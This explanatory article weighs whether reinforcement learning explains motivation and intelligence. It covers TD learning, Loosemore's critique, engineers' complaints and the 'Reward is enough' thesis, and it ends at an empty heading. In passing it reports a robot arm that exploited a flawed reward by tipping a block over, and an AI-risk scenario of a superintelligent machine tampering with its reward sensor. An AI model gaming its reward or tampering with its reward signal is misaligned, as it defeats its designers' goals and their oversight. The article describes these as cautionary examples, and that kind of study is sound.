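# Whether reinforcement learning alone can explain motivation and adaptive behaviour

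## What reinforcement learning is

Reinforcement learning is learning what to do from a numerical reward. A learner tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total. Nobody shows it the right action. The study of animal learning inspired many of the main methods. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train programs that play games or control machines, while psychologists and neuroscientists use it to explain why animals and people behave as they do.

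Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning explains. Critics argue that working systems succeed because of what engineers build around the reward-driven learning, and some see it as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by stimulus, response and reinforcement. Defenders reply that the surrounding parts exist to help the system obtain reward. The two sides often use the same words to mean different things, so the disagreement is hard to follow without definitions.

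### The problem

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, starts with the problem of an agent interacting with an environment. The agent is whatever learns and chooses, and the environment is everything else. At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. Its aim is to maximize the total reward over the long run.

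One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The state is its battery charge, either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to its base and recharge. Each can brings a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching yields more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the action that brings the most reward now may be a poor choice over the whole day.

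In mathematical terms the environment is a set of probabilities:

$$p(s', r \mid s, a) = \Pr(S_{t+1}=s',\ R_{t+1}=r \mid S_t=s,\ A_t=a)$$

This is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. The formula assumes that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A problem of this form is called a Markov decision process. The agent usually does not know these probabilities. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, it starts with only a list of the possible states and actions and has to discover the rest by acting.

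Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. The environment therefore includes parts of the body, such as a robot's motors or an animal's muscles, and, in both robots and animals, whatever computes the reward.

The agent's side of the exchange is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. What the policy should maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

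$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no end. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here. Without discounting, a robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze gets the same total whether it escapes slowly or quickly. Sutton and Barto note that designers often use a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, so that a faster escape gives a higher total.

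The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it under a given policy, and the value of an action is the same expectation once the agent has taken that action:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s] \qquad q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a]$$

A state's value is a forecast of the rewards that will follow it, so a state that brings no immediate reward can still have a high value. An agent that knew the action values of the best possible policy could take the highest-valued action every time. A learning agent has only estimates, and it can improve them only by trying actions, including some that currently look worse. A common compromise is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with some small probability.

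Reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning, in which a teacher supplies the correct answer for each training example. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes reinforcement learning as a weaker form of supervised learning, because the reward indicates only whether the learner is doing the task correctly. Sutton and Barto classify it as a separate kind of learning, partly because a supervised learner never has to decide what to try next.

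### Three uses of the name

The term "reinforcement learning" can refer to the problem just described or to a family of methods, such as Q-learning and policy gradients (both explained below), that use the reward received to change behaviour or value estimates. In psychology and neuroscience, it often refers to the hypothesis that animal and human brains learn by something like these methods. The neurons that release dopamine are the usual candidate for carrying the learning signal.

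Sutton and Barto use "reinforcement learning" to name a problem, a class of methods and a research field, and they warn that failing to separate the problem from the methods causes many of the field's confusions. They define the subject by the problem, and count any method well suited to solving it as a reinforcement learning method. On that definition, a program that learns the layout of a maze and plans a route through it qualifies as much as one that learns by trial and error, strengthening whatever actions came before a reward. Critics tend to have the second kind of program in mind. Whether the defenders' claim has any content under such a wide definition is a separate dispute.

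Evidence about reinforcement learning in one sense of the term does not automatically support claims about it in another. If a robot learns to walk using Q-learning, the method can solve that robot's problem, but this does not directly show how a foal learns. A biologist may also describe a bird's foraging as a reinforcement learning problem without assuming anything about how the bird's brain solves it. Sutton and Barto are careful about this distinction. They write as engineers studying idealised learning situations and discuss psychology and neuroscience in separate chapters.

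### The reward prediction error

Rewards often come long after the actions that earned them. A chess player may lose because of a move made thirty moves earlier. The main method for dealing with this delay is based on the fact that, by definition, the return from the current step is the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Taking expectations on both sides gives the same relation between the values of neighbouring states, known as the Bellman equation:

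$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1} + \gamma v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s]$$

The agent does not know the true values $v_\pi$. It has estimates, written $V$. If the estimates were right, $V(S_t)$ would on average equal $R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$. On any particular step the two will differ, and the difference is the reward prediction error:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

Sutton and Barto call it the temporal-difference error; Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses both names. The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new one:

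$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

A positive error means that things turned out better than predicted. It can occur without a reward, when the agent enters a state with a high estimated value.

In a simple example, an agent moves through a chain of five states, A to E. Every run starts at A, moves one state to the right at each step, and ends after E. The last step brings a reward of 1 and all the others bring 0. The agent has no choices to make, so only its predictions change. All estimates start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), and the value after the end is 0.

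On the first run, the step from A to B brings no reward, and the error is $0 + 0 - 0 = 0$. The same holds at B, C and D. At E the reward arrives, the error is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$, and $V(E)$ rises to 0.5. On the second run, the step from D to E again brings no reward, but the error is $0 + 0.5 - 0 = 0.5$, and $V(D)$ rises to 0.25. At E the error is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, which raises $V(E)$ to 0.75. Further runs update the values in the same way.

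| After run | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(D) | V(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.688 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.969 |

The true value of every state is 1, because every run ends in the reward. The reward's effect on the estimates spreads back one state per run. $V(E)$ passes 0.9 on the fourth run and $V(A)$ only on the fourteenth. With a hundred states, the estimate for the first would not change until the hundredth run. A larger $\alpha$ would change each estimate by more per update, but the effect would still spread back only one state per run. A real agent must also reach the reward through its own actions before any of the estimates can change.

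An alternative is to wait until the run is over and then move the estimate for each visited state towards the return that followed. On the chain, this would change all five estimates after a single run, but it does not use the connections between states. Suppose an agent has visited state X once. That visit led to Y, and the run ended without any reward. The agent has visited Y eight times, including this one, and six of those visits ended with a reward of 1. Averaging the returns gives X a value of 0. Learning from prediction errors, applied repeatedly to the same data, gives X a value of 3/4, because X leads to Y and Y is worth 3/4. Most people would consider 3/4 the better estimate. Sutton and Barto compared the two approaches on a five-state walk in which each step went left or right at random, and learning from prediction errors did consistently better.

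The agent can also take a middle course, adding up several actual rewards before it uses an estimate, so that the outcome of each run changes the estimates for several earlier states. On a longer walk of 19 states, Sutton and Barto found that an intermediate number of steps worked best.

To learn what to do, and not merely what to expect, the agent keeps estimates for actions. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, applies the same correction to them:

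$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\,[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) - Q(S_t, A_t)]$$

The term with "max" is the estimate for the best action available in the next state.

### Policy gradients

*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that learn at several time scales, distinguishes value-based methods like Q-learning from those that adjust the policy itself. A policy-gradient method gives the policy adjustable numbers $\theta$, in practice often the weights of a neural network, and changes them in the direction that raises the expected return. In its simplest form the rule is $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A_t \mid S_t)$, which makes the action just taken more likely in proportion to the return that followed. For example, a policy might have one number for "left" and one for "right", and choose each action with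 a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its number. Both numbers start at 0, so the odds are even. The agent goes right and the return is 1. With a step size of 0.4, the number for "right" rises to 0.2, the number for "left" falls to −0.2, and the probability of going right becomes about 0.60. A return of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.40. When a long run brings a single reward at the end, that reward strengthens every action in the run, useful or not, so it takes many runs to tell which actions are useful. Engineers therefore often subtract a predicted value from the return, so that an action becomes more likely only when the return is higher than predicted.

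### Learning with and without a model

The learning described so far is model-free, meaning that the agent doesn't need to represent what its actions lead to. The learner on the chain has a number for each state and a rule for changing the numbers, but it never represents the fact that D comes before E. A model-based learner also learns what follows what, and uses those predictions to plan. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, lists the model as an optional element of a reinforcement learning system, alongside the policy, the reward and the value function. If the reward at the end of the chain disappeared after long training, the model-free learner's estimate for A would first change on the fifth run. A model-based learner could recompute all five values as soon as it found the reward gone.

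Sutton and Barto measured how much a model speeds up learning in a small maze with 47 positions and a reward only at the goal. Their program, Dyna-Q, built its model by recording the result of every move it made. After each real move, it replayed some remembered moves at random and applied the Q-learning update to them as if they had just happened. Without replay, it took about 25 runs to reach near-best performance. With five replayed moves per real move it took about five runs, and with fifty it took three. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's benefit, because the learner without replay used one-step updates, and Sutton and Barto note that a multi-step method would have done better. Still, the reward and the update rule were the same in all three cases. The cases differed in how much the program used its knowledge of where moves lead, and it did not need reward to acquire that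 knowledge.

### The added parts

A working system contains a good deal besides the update that reward drives. These additions fall into eight kinds:

- Hand-made reward terms pay the agent for progress, or penalise side effects, when the task's own reward is rare or incomplete.
- Learned representations turn raw input into features under which similar situations look alike; pretraining builds them from a large body of data, usually by prediction, before any reward comes in.
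- Models and search predict what actions lead to and compare possible futures.
- Memory keeps past observations available when the present one is not enough to act on.
- Exploration bonuses add reward for trying what the agent has seldom tried.
- Human demonstrations provide examples of good behaviour to copy.
- Stabilising code keeps value estimates from inflating or diverging during training.
- The designer's choice of inputs and actions settles, before learning starts, what the agent can perceive and do.

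Some of these are harder to separate from the reward-driven core than the list suggests. An exploration bonus is itself a reward, and the agent learns from it by the same rule. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps. Ordinary Dyna-Q never found it, because its model contained no such path and more planning only reinforced the old route. A second version, which added a bonus for each move that grew with the time since the agent had last tried it, found the shorter path. That success could be attributed either to reward learning or to the person who wrote the bonus.

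Hand-made reward terms raise the same difficulty. A robot arm that earns 1 for each object it puts in place may also receive a small penalty for jerky movement, which encodes some of the designer's knowledge as a number. Sutton and Barto advise against putting much knowledge into the reward. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game, so they recommend rewarding it only for winning and putting any prior knowledge into the initial policy or value estimates.

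Code that stabilises learning also affects what an agent learns. Q-learning uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which is more often too high than too low. In one small test problem, this bias led the program to favour an action that loses reward on average. Keeping two sets of estimates, one to pick the best action and the other to judge it, almost removed the fault.

Representations matter most when the agent can encounter only a small fraction of the possible situations. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, far too many for a table with one entry per position, so Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program used a neural network to apply what it learned from one position to similar ones. Sutton and Barto write that reinforcement learning systems need supervised learning methods most for this kind of generalization. States and actions must be chosen before this learning starts,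 and they concede that choosing how to represent them is at present "more art than science". Their book mostly takes the state as given, as if some preprocessing system had already produced it.

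## The argument that the added parts do most of the work

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive psychologist who also works on AI safety, thinks reward explains almost nothing once the added parts are accounted for. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* (Loosemore, 2016) argues that psychologists spent decades patching a reward theory of the mind before abandoning it, and that AI researchers are now repeating this history. The essay was posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 31 October 2016 and has 50 comments, many of them his own replies to critics (GreaterWrong, 2016).

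He was writing against a scenario from discussions of AI risk, in which a machine becomes superintelligent through reinforcement learning and then does something disastrous for the sake of reward, such as tampering with the sensor that reports it. He argued that nobody could build such a machine and that donors who paid for research on it were wasting their money. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

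1. Behaviourists held that when a reward follows an action, the connection between the situation and the action grows stronger, and that such connections explain everything important about behaviour.
2. Most realistic behaviour does not fit the theory, because the rewards come too late and there are far too many possible actions to try.
3. Behaviourists therefore added parts to the theory, such as a record of past actions that the animal occasionally reviews.
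4. The added parts were not themselves reward learning, and they came to do most of the explaining.
5. That left the reward term with nothing to do, so psychologists dropped it and studied the added parts directly.
6. AI researchers are going the same way. Their reward-driven programs either perform very simple tasks or depend on added parts.
7. Reinforcement learning will therefore never control a whole machine as intelligent as a person.

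To show that the theory fails to explain realistic behaviour, he describes a student who lives in poverty through years of college and gets a good job at the end. The student has not gone to college many times and learned that it leads to a good job. Another student, working on an equation in a library, applies L'Hôpital's rule (a technique for finding limits) and does not climb on the table and sing, though both actions are available. He thinks each student's analysis of the situation explains the behaviour. The essay does not discuss learning from prediction errors, which can cope with delayed rewards. But that method also needs repetition, which the college student has not had. It took fourteen runs even on the five-state chain.

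He bases his claim that AI is repeating this history partly on a 2008 reinforcement learning competition. The entrants' programs had to drive an underpowered car up a hill, play Tetris, hover a simulated helicopter and keep a ball away from opponents in simulated football. He considered hovering an insect-level task, no matter how smoothly the programs did it.

A commenter, Phil, objected that the essay treated reinforcement learning as a direct mapping from stimuli to actions. Loosemore answered that intermediate steps change nothing until they become clever enough to dominate the behaviour. He added that some of the machinery is hidden because experimenters use their own intelligence to prepare the inputs. A programmer who supplies a pendulum's angle and speed as numbers has already solved the problem of seeing the pendulum. Removing parts of the program one at a time would not reveal this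 contribution, because the programmer made it outside the program.

### What the behaviourists did

The history begins with B. F. Skinner's experiments on rats and pigeons. He put a rat in a box with a bar that released a food pellet when pressed, and the rat soon pressed it more often. If the pellet came only when a light flashed, the rat learned to press only then. Skinner called the pellet a reinforcer, meaning a stimulus that increases the strength of the response it follows. He measured that strength by how fast the animal kept responding after the pellets stopped.

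Loosemore presents behaviourism as a theory that the rat's mind contains a set of connections, each with a numerical strength. That does not describe Skinner very well. In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* (1950), Skinner objected to explaining behaviour by events at some other level, whether in the nervous system or in an inferred mind. The critical study *Burrhus F. Skinner* describes him as a theorist "who now espouses no theory".

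The best record of the patching is Chomsky's (1959) hostile review of Skinner's 1957 book *Verbal Behavior*. It described how other behaviourists, who held that a reward works by reducing a drive such as hunger, had dealt with awkward results. When rats learned a maze without any food, these theorists proposed an exploratory drive. Monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window, and they solved mechanical puzzles simply left in their cages. The theorists could also explain these results by adding drives for curiosity and manipulation. But as Chomsky pointed out, the only evidence for such drives was the learning they were supposed to explain.

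Skinner rejected drive reduction, but his own theory had a different problem. "Reinforcement" had a definite meaning in his experimental box, but *Verbal Behavior* used it to explain why a man talks to himself, why a child imitates the sound of an aeroplane, and why an author writes for readers who will live centuries later. The reinforcing event could happen when the person was absent, or exist only in the imagination. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had become a cover term for "X wants Y" or "X likes Y", and explained nothing. He made a similar complaint about responses. An experimenter decides in advance that one press of the bar is one response, but nobody has settled where one response ends and the next begins in ordinary speech. This part of his review supports Loosemore's point about invisible machinery, because Skinner's apparatus supplied definitions that his theory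 lacked outside the box.

Skinner presented his book as an interpretation of everyday facts, not as a report of experiments. This excuses the lack of data, but it doesn't make the meaning of "reinforcement" clearer.

Chomsky's review only partly supports Loosemore's history. Loosemore says the added parts grew until reward had no role left. Chomsky mainly documents the reward term broadening, through extra drives in some theories and looser definitions in Skinner's, until it could cover any behaviour. Reward ends up explaining little in both histories, but they point to different risks for AI. A programmer has to specify how reward is computed before the program learns anything, so the term cannot be stretched afterwards to fit whatever the program does. Specifying reward in advance does not, however, prevent the added parts from producing most of the program's behaviour.

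### Whether psychologists gave up reward learning

Loosemore writes that reinforcement learning has become "an irrelevance in explanations of human cognition", which overstates the change. Chomsky wrote that reinforcement "undoubtedly plays a significant role" in keeping up verbal behaviour, along with other motives that nobody understood. He also listed it among the factors that matter in learning a language, with casual observation, natural inquisitiveness and the child's remarkable ability to generalise. He denied that adults must carefully reward the right sounds for children to learn to speak, and pointed to the children of immigrants, who pick up a second language in the street with amazing speed.

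Research on reward and learning in animals also continued. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from the difference between the outcome they get and the one they expect, an idea closely related to the reward prediction error. In the comments under his essay, Loosemore says he believes that reinforcement learning does occur in humans, at a low level.

Behaviourism declined for reasons beyond his claim that "it never worked". *Skinner and Chomsky thirty years later* attributes the decline of Skinner's approach to language to intellectual taste, the legacy of the 1960s, the appeal of a humanism that credits people with a fixed nature, and the way linguists saw their own discipline. It also describes a climate more favourable to behaviourism by the late 1980s. Still, most psychologists gave up the belief that a history of reinforcement could explain language and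 reasoning with little reference to the structure of the mind. The failure of that programme is a fair warning to anyone who makes the same claim for machines, but it gives no reason to think that reward never has any effect.

### Reward in control of a whole system

Loosemore limits his argument to what he calls the global level, where reward governs the system as a whole. There, he says, a usable reward signal is almost impossible to find, and the system faces a vast number of possible courses of action, which may take years to carry out. He does not object to reinforcement learning in a small circuit with a clear reward and short sequences of actions, but he denies that such circuits reveal anything about the motives of the whole system. He compares this to computers, which do all their basic arithmetic in binary even though a program at the highest level need not deal in binary numbers.

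The restriction protects Loosemore from easy counterexamples, such as a brain region that learns from reward, but it also makes it harder to find anyone who holds the view he attacks. A commenter called gjm looked through the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, the index of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a selection of LessWrong posts, and found no prediction that reinforcement learning alone would produce a superintelligence. Loosemore answered that people who defended such scenarios in conversation always fell back on reinforcement learning when he pressed them, but his readers had no way to check this.

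The division into global and local also fits many real programs badly. In a network trained to play one video game, a single reward may adjust every connection, so reward governs the whole system. But the system deals only with that game, which has a clear score and fairly short sequences of actions. Loosemore considers such programs too trivial to matter. Whether he is right depends on how far the same methods extend to larger environments, and his argument for a limit rests on the amount of computation they would need.

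### The dilemma about clever parts

Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought the essay attacked an outdated idea. He cited Sutton and Barto's broad definition of a reinforcement learning method and pointed out that it does not require a method to try actions at random without understanding what they mean.

Loosemore replied that Sutton and Barto were bringing in extra machinery to make the theory work, just as the behaviourists had. If the extra machinery is simple, he argued, the system cannot cope with real situations. If it is clever, it consists of thousands of components that together work out what to do, and it makes no sense to then make the final decision by maximising one number, because that would throw away whatever subtlety the components had achieved. To his knowledge, nobody had ever got such a system to work.

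Sotala is right that the failure of a lever-pressing theory is weak evidence against methods that plan. But if his definition counts every successful method as reinforcement learning, a success doesn't show how much the reward-driven update contributed to it.

The claim about clever parts is weaker than it looks. Suppose a chess program has examined thousands of continuations and gives three moves a 61%, 58% and 20% chance of winning. The percentages leave out the reasons, but the program used those reasons to calculate them, and it needs only a ranking to choose a move. Loosemore also conflates reward with value. The reward in chess comes at the end of the game, whereas the program selects a move using an estimate of value, which can draw on everything the other parts have worked out. By the time he wrote, AlphaGo had already beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol by combining human examples,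 search and learning from rewards.

Other commenters accepted much of Loosemore's description but rejected his conclusion. One agreed that the interesting work in modern systems happens outside the reward-driven core, but thought an incomplete solution could still be part of the complete one. Another called reinforcement learning "necessary but not sufficient" for adaptive intelligence. In this commenter's view of the human mind, large-scale learning without reward turns sensation into useful abstractions, and a crude, error-prone reward learner uses them to choose actions. The commenter based this on introspection, observing that people are superb at perception and poor at planning. Loosemore replied that the commenter had given no proof and that his own essay had already dealt with the claim.

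The essay argues that the parts added to reinforcement learning contribute most to a system's performance, but a part that contributes little can still be indispensable. Sutton and Barto's maze program, Dyna-Q, owed most of its speed to its record of where moves lead. Without any reward, though, the same program could have had a perfect map and no preference for the goal over any other square. It needed some source of preference, but the programmer could have supplied one without a reward by naming the goal square and telling the program to find the shortest route. The example therefore does not prove that reinforcement learning is necessary, but it does show that measuring how much each part contributes will not tell us which parts the system can do without.

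### Engineers with similar complaints

Two years later, people who worked with these methods published complaints that overlap with Loosemore's. Alex Irpan was working on robotics at Google. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, wrote that when people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. ("Deep" means that the program uses a large neural network.)

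He had once trained a program to balance a simulated pendulum, which is among the easiest such tasks. The program took in three numbers and put out one, and its reward rose steadily as the pendulum approached the vertical. Three of his ten runs failed, although they differed from the others only in their random starting conditions. He also collected examples of badly chosen rewards. In one experiment, a robot arm was supposed to pick up a red block, but its reward depended on the height of the block's bottom face, so it learned to tip the block over instead.

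Irpan came closest to Loosemore when he compared reinforcement learning with planning. Simulated robots that planned their movements using the physics simulator itself, on hardware from 2012, moved about as well as robots trained extensively by reinforcement learning. He asked why anyone should bother training a policy if planning helps this much. He acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because the planner had a perfect model of its world and the learner had none. He also described an early program for the video game *Dota 2* that relied on built-in parts that a spectator would not notice. It followed a hard-coded list of items to buy and presumably got its information directly from the game's software, so it never had to interpret the screen.

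In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, published in The Gradient, Kurenkov (2018) objected to what he called pure reinforcement learning, in which the agent starts with no knowledge except a list of possible actions. He compared it to learning a board game from a friend who explains which moves are legal but not how to win. You might barely win a game after weeks of play and thousands of defeats, whereas a sensible person would ask what the aim was. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human examples, needed a day and thousands of lifetimes' worth of games to reach a standard that the weakest human player reaches easily.

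Kurenkov and Irpan both saw that reinforcement learning does badly without added parts, and concluded that it needed more of them. Kurenkov wanted agents to receive instructions, demonstrations and experience from earlier tasks. Irpan suggested learned models, better starting knowledge, and using reinforcement learning only to refine a system that had already learned another way. Loosemore had taken the same kind of dependence as a reason to abandon the approach.

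Their descriptions are now out of date. Irpan could name only two products or services that clearly used deep reinforcement learning, both at Google. Developers of language models have since routinely followed his last suggestion, training a model on text first and with reward afterwards. He also said that people wrongly assumed Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of walking robots, used reinforcement learning. By 2025 the company was demonstrating a humanoid robot, Atlas, that had learned to run and crawl through reinforcement learning, guided by recorded human movements.

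### Whether the cost grows exponentially

Loosemore argues that reinforcement learning is limited because the resources it needs grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. In his examples, balancing a stick takes an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist's circuit board, flying a model helicopter takes a PC, and playing Go or Atari games takes tens of thousands of processor cores. An artificial rat that could get by in the real world would take more than all the computing power on the planet, and learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in the local cluster of galaxies. Matching Winnie-the-Pooh would require turning every molecule in the universe into a computer. He offers no measurements for the harder tasks and is plainly joking about them, but he means the exponential growth seriously. In the comments, he explains that a system governed by reward needs a very long time to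 gather enough experience of competing policies to compare them.

For a learner that searches blindly, he is right. Suppose that a reward comes only after one exact sequence of $T$ actions, with $k$ choices at each step. A learner acting at random finds it with probability

$$P = k^{-T}$$

on each attempt. With two choices and 20 steps, that is about one chance in a million. With 40 steps it is about one in a trillion. But if the learner gets feedback after every step, it can settle each choice separately, and 20 steps take at most 40 tries. A hand-made reward for progress can supply such feedback, and a demonstration may make the search unnecessary. A commenter made a similar point when he denied that reinforcement learning as such has exponential costs: they depend on the method the agent uses to predict its future reward.

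The amounts of computing that engineers reported soon afterwards were large but far below the ladder's. Irpan cites a 2017 experiment in which simulated bodies learned to run over obstacles in about 6,400 hours of processor time. He also shows that programs came to need less play to learn a fixed set of Atari games. One from 2015 had not reached the typical human score after 200 million frames, while one from 2017 reached it after 18 million. Kurenkov reports that a later *Dota 2* system used 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips. That is a few times what Loosemore allotted to Go, which Kurenkov considers a far simpler game.

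In 2020, Josh Merel and colleagues described a simulated rat in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*. They gave it a camera and trained it to jump gaps, forage in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl and tap a ball twice with the right interval between taps. The network that controlled its body learned from reward. The added parts included a memory, hand-made reward terms for things like running at a set speed, and, for the bowl, guidance from a network already trained on that task. In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues, in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviors*, trained a virtual rat to copy the recorded movements of real ones. It was rewarded for matching them closely, so the recordings largely determined what the reward was.

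Neither animal had to find real food or survive outside a simulator, so neither quite reaches Loosemore's rung. Still, they came much closer than his estimate would allow, running on research laboratories' computers. The same goes for cooking. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented a robot model, $\pi^*_{0.6}$, that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. It first learned from many demonstrations, then improved through reward and human corrections. Making espresso is much simpler than cooking a meal, but the robot did it in a real room rather than a simulator.

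None of these systems learned from reward alone, so they do not refute his claim that pure reinforcement learning scales badly. They do count against the other half of his dilemma, his claim to Sotala that reinforcement learning "stops working when the other stuff becomes clever" and that researchers then abandon the reward signal. The virtual rats and the coffee-making robot had many other components and still learned from reward.

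## The argument that reward is enough

When commenters asked Loosemore who believed that reward learning could produce a whole mind, he could point only to private conversations. Five years later, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published something close to that view. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and all its abilities serve the single purpose of maximising reward. Silver had led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton co-wrote the textbook with Barto.

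They make three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others:

1. We can understand every ability that belongs to intelligence as something that helps an agent obtain reward in its environment. This is the reward-is-enough hypothesis.
2. The choice of reward matters little. In a rich enough environment, many different rewards would call for much the same abilities.
3. An agent that learned by trial and error to maximise reward in such an environment could acquire those abilities. The authors call this a conjecture. If it is right, they write, it offers "a complete pathway" to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can pursue as wide a range of goals as a person can.

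"Reward is enough" distinguishes its hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can express every goal. Its own hypothesis concerns which abilities would emerge while an agent pursued any one goal.

### The squirrel and the pebble collector

AI researchers have usually given each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures for vision or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues start instead with a squirrel whose only reward is being less hungry. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to mislead other squirrels so they don't steal its stores. Perception, movement, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve the one goal.

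"Reward is enough" argues that a single goal, maximising reward, explains more about an animal's abilities than a list of separate objectives would. An animal that can tell crocodiles from logs has solved a classification problem, but that description leaves out why the animal needs to solve it. A single goal also explains why the abilities work together. The paper does not claim that each squirrel learned all its abilities from being hungry, since it may have inherited some of them.

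A pebble-collecting agent illustrates the claim that any one of many rewards would be enough to produce intelligence. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it picks up a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry stone and shape new pebbles, or set up a corporation.

An agent can collect pebbles by walking along the nearest beach, which takes none of these skills. Maximising the pebble reward requires them only if the agent gives enough weight to the distant future. Suppose the beach yields 50 pebbles a day forever, while building a quarry yields nothing for a year and 10,000 a day after that. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ per day, the beach is worth $50/(1-0.9) = 500$. The quarry is worth $0.9^{365} \times 10{,}000/(1-0.9)$, which is practically zero, so an agent that maximises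 reward stays on the beach. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the beach is worth 50,000 and the quarry about 6.9 million, so the agent builds the quarry. Silver and colleagues leave open how the agent should add up its rewards, so the second claim needs a condition about time as well as one about the richness of the environment.

The example also shows how much the first claim differs from the third. Even when the quarry is by far the better plan, a learner that relies on trial and error goes a year without a pebble before it has any evidence that quarrying yields them.

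### How the added parts fit in

Silver and colleagues define an agent as any system that chooses its actions on the basis of everything it has observed and done so far:

$$A_t = \alpha(H_t), \qquad H_t = O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, O_t$$

Here $O_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $H_t$ is the history and $\alpha$ is the agent. $\alpha$ is restricted only by practical limits, such as the size of a computer's memory or the number of neurons in a brain. A planner, a memory and a pretrained network would all be parts of $\alpha$. The reward-is-enough hypothesis predicts such parts, because a rich environment rewards agents that can perceive, remember, predict and plan. Loosemore took them as a sign that reward was failing to explain behaviour, but "Reward is enough" describes representation learning, value prediction, model learning and planning as subgoals into which an agent can divide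 the task of maximising reward.

"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, as its main example. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the game ended. It learned to play openings, tactics and endgames well without a separate objective for each.

Hand-made reward terms are harder to reconcile with this argument. "Reward is enough" acknowledges that a designer can induce almost any behaviour by choosing a reward for it, such as rewarding an agent for every object it identifies correctly. The paper makes the much stronger claim that abilities arise from rewards that were not chosen to produce them. If a kitchen robot learned to grasp plates only after its designer rewarded it for closing its fingers, then the reward for cleanliness was not enough in practice. The paper does allow an agent to use an internal reward that differs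 from the design goal, provided the internal reward serves that goal.

An ablation would not settle the matter for the other parts. If an engineer removed an agent's memory and its score halved, Loosemore could say that the memory had accounted for half the score, and Silver could say that the drop shows why a reward-maximising agent needs memory. Both descriptions fit the result, which is one source of the complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object instead to the idea that a single number is a sufficient reward signal.

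"Reward is enough" also uses its definition of an agent to answer the comparison with behaviourism. It acknowledges that the view of language as reward-seeking goes back to Skinner, but says that its agent, unlike the behaviourists' animal, can construct and use internal state. For example, if two squirrels look at the same patch of snow, only the one that remembers burying a nut there will dig. This answers the objection that reinforcement learning must connect each stimulus directly to a response, but not Chomsky's complaint that "reinforcement" had lost any definite meaning outside the laboratory. The paper suggests that a squirrel might maximise satiation, survival time, freedom from pain or reproductive success, and offers no way to tell which.

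### What the authors concede

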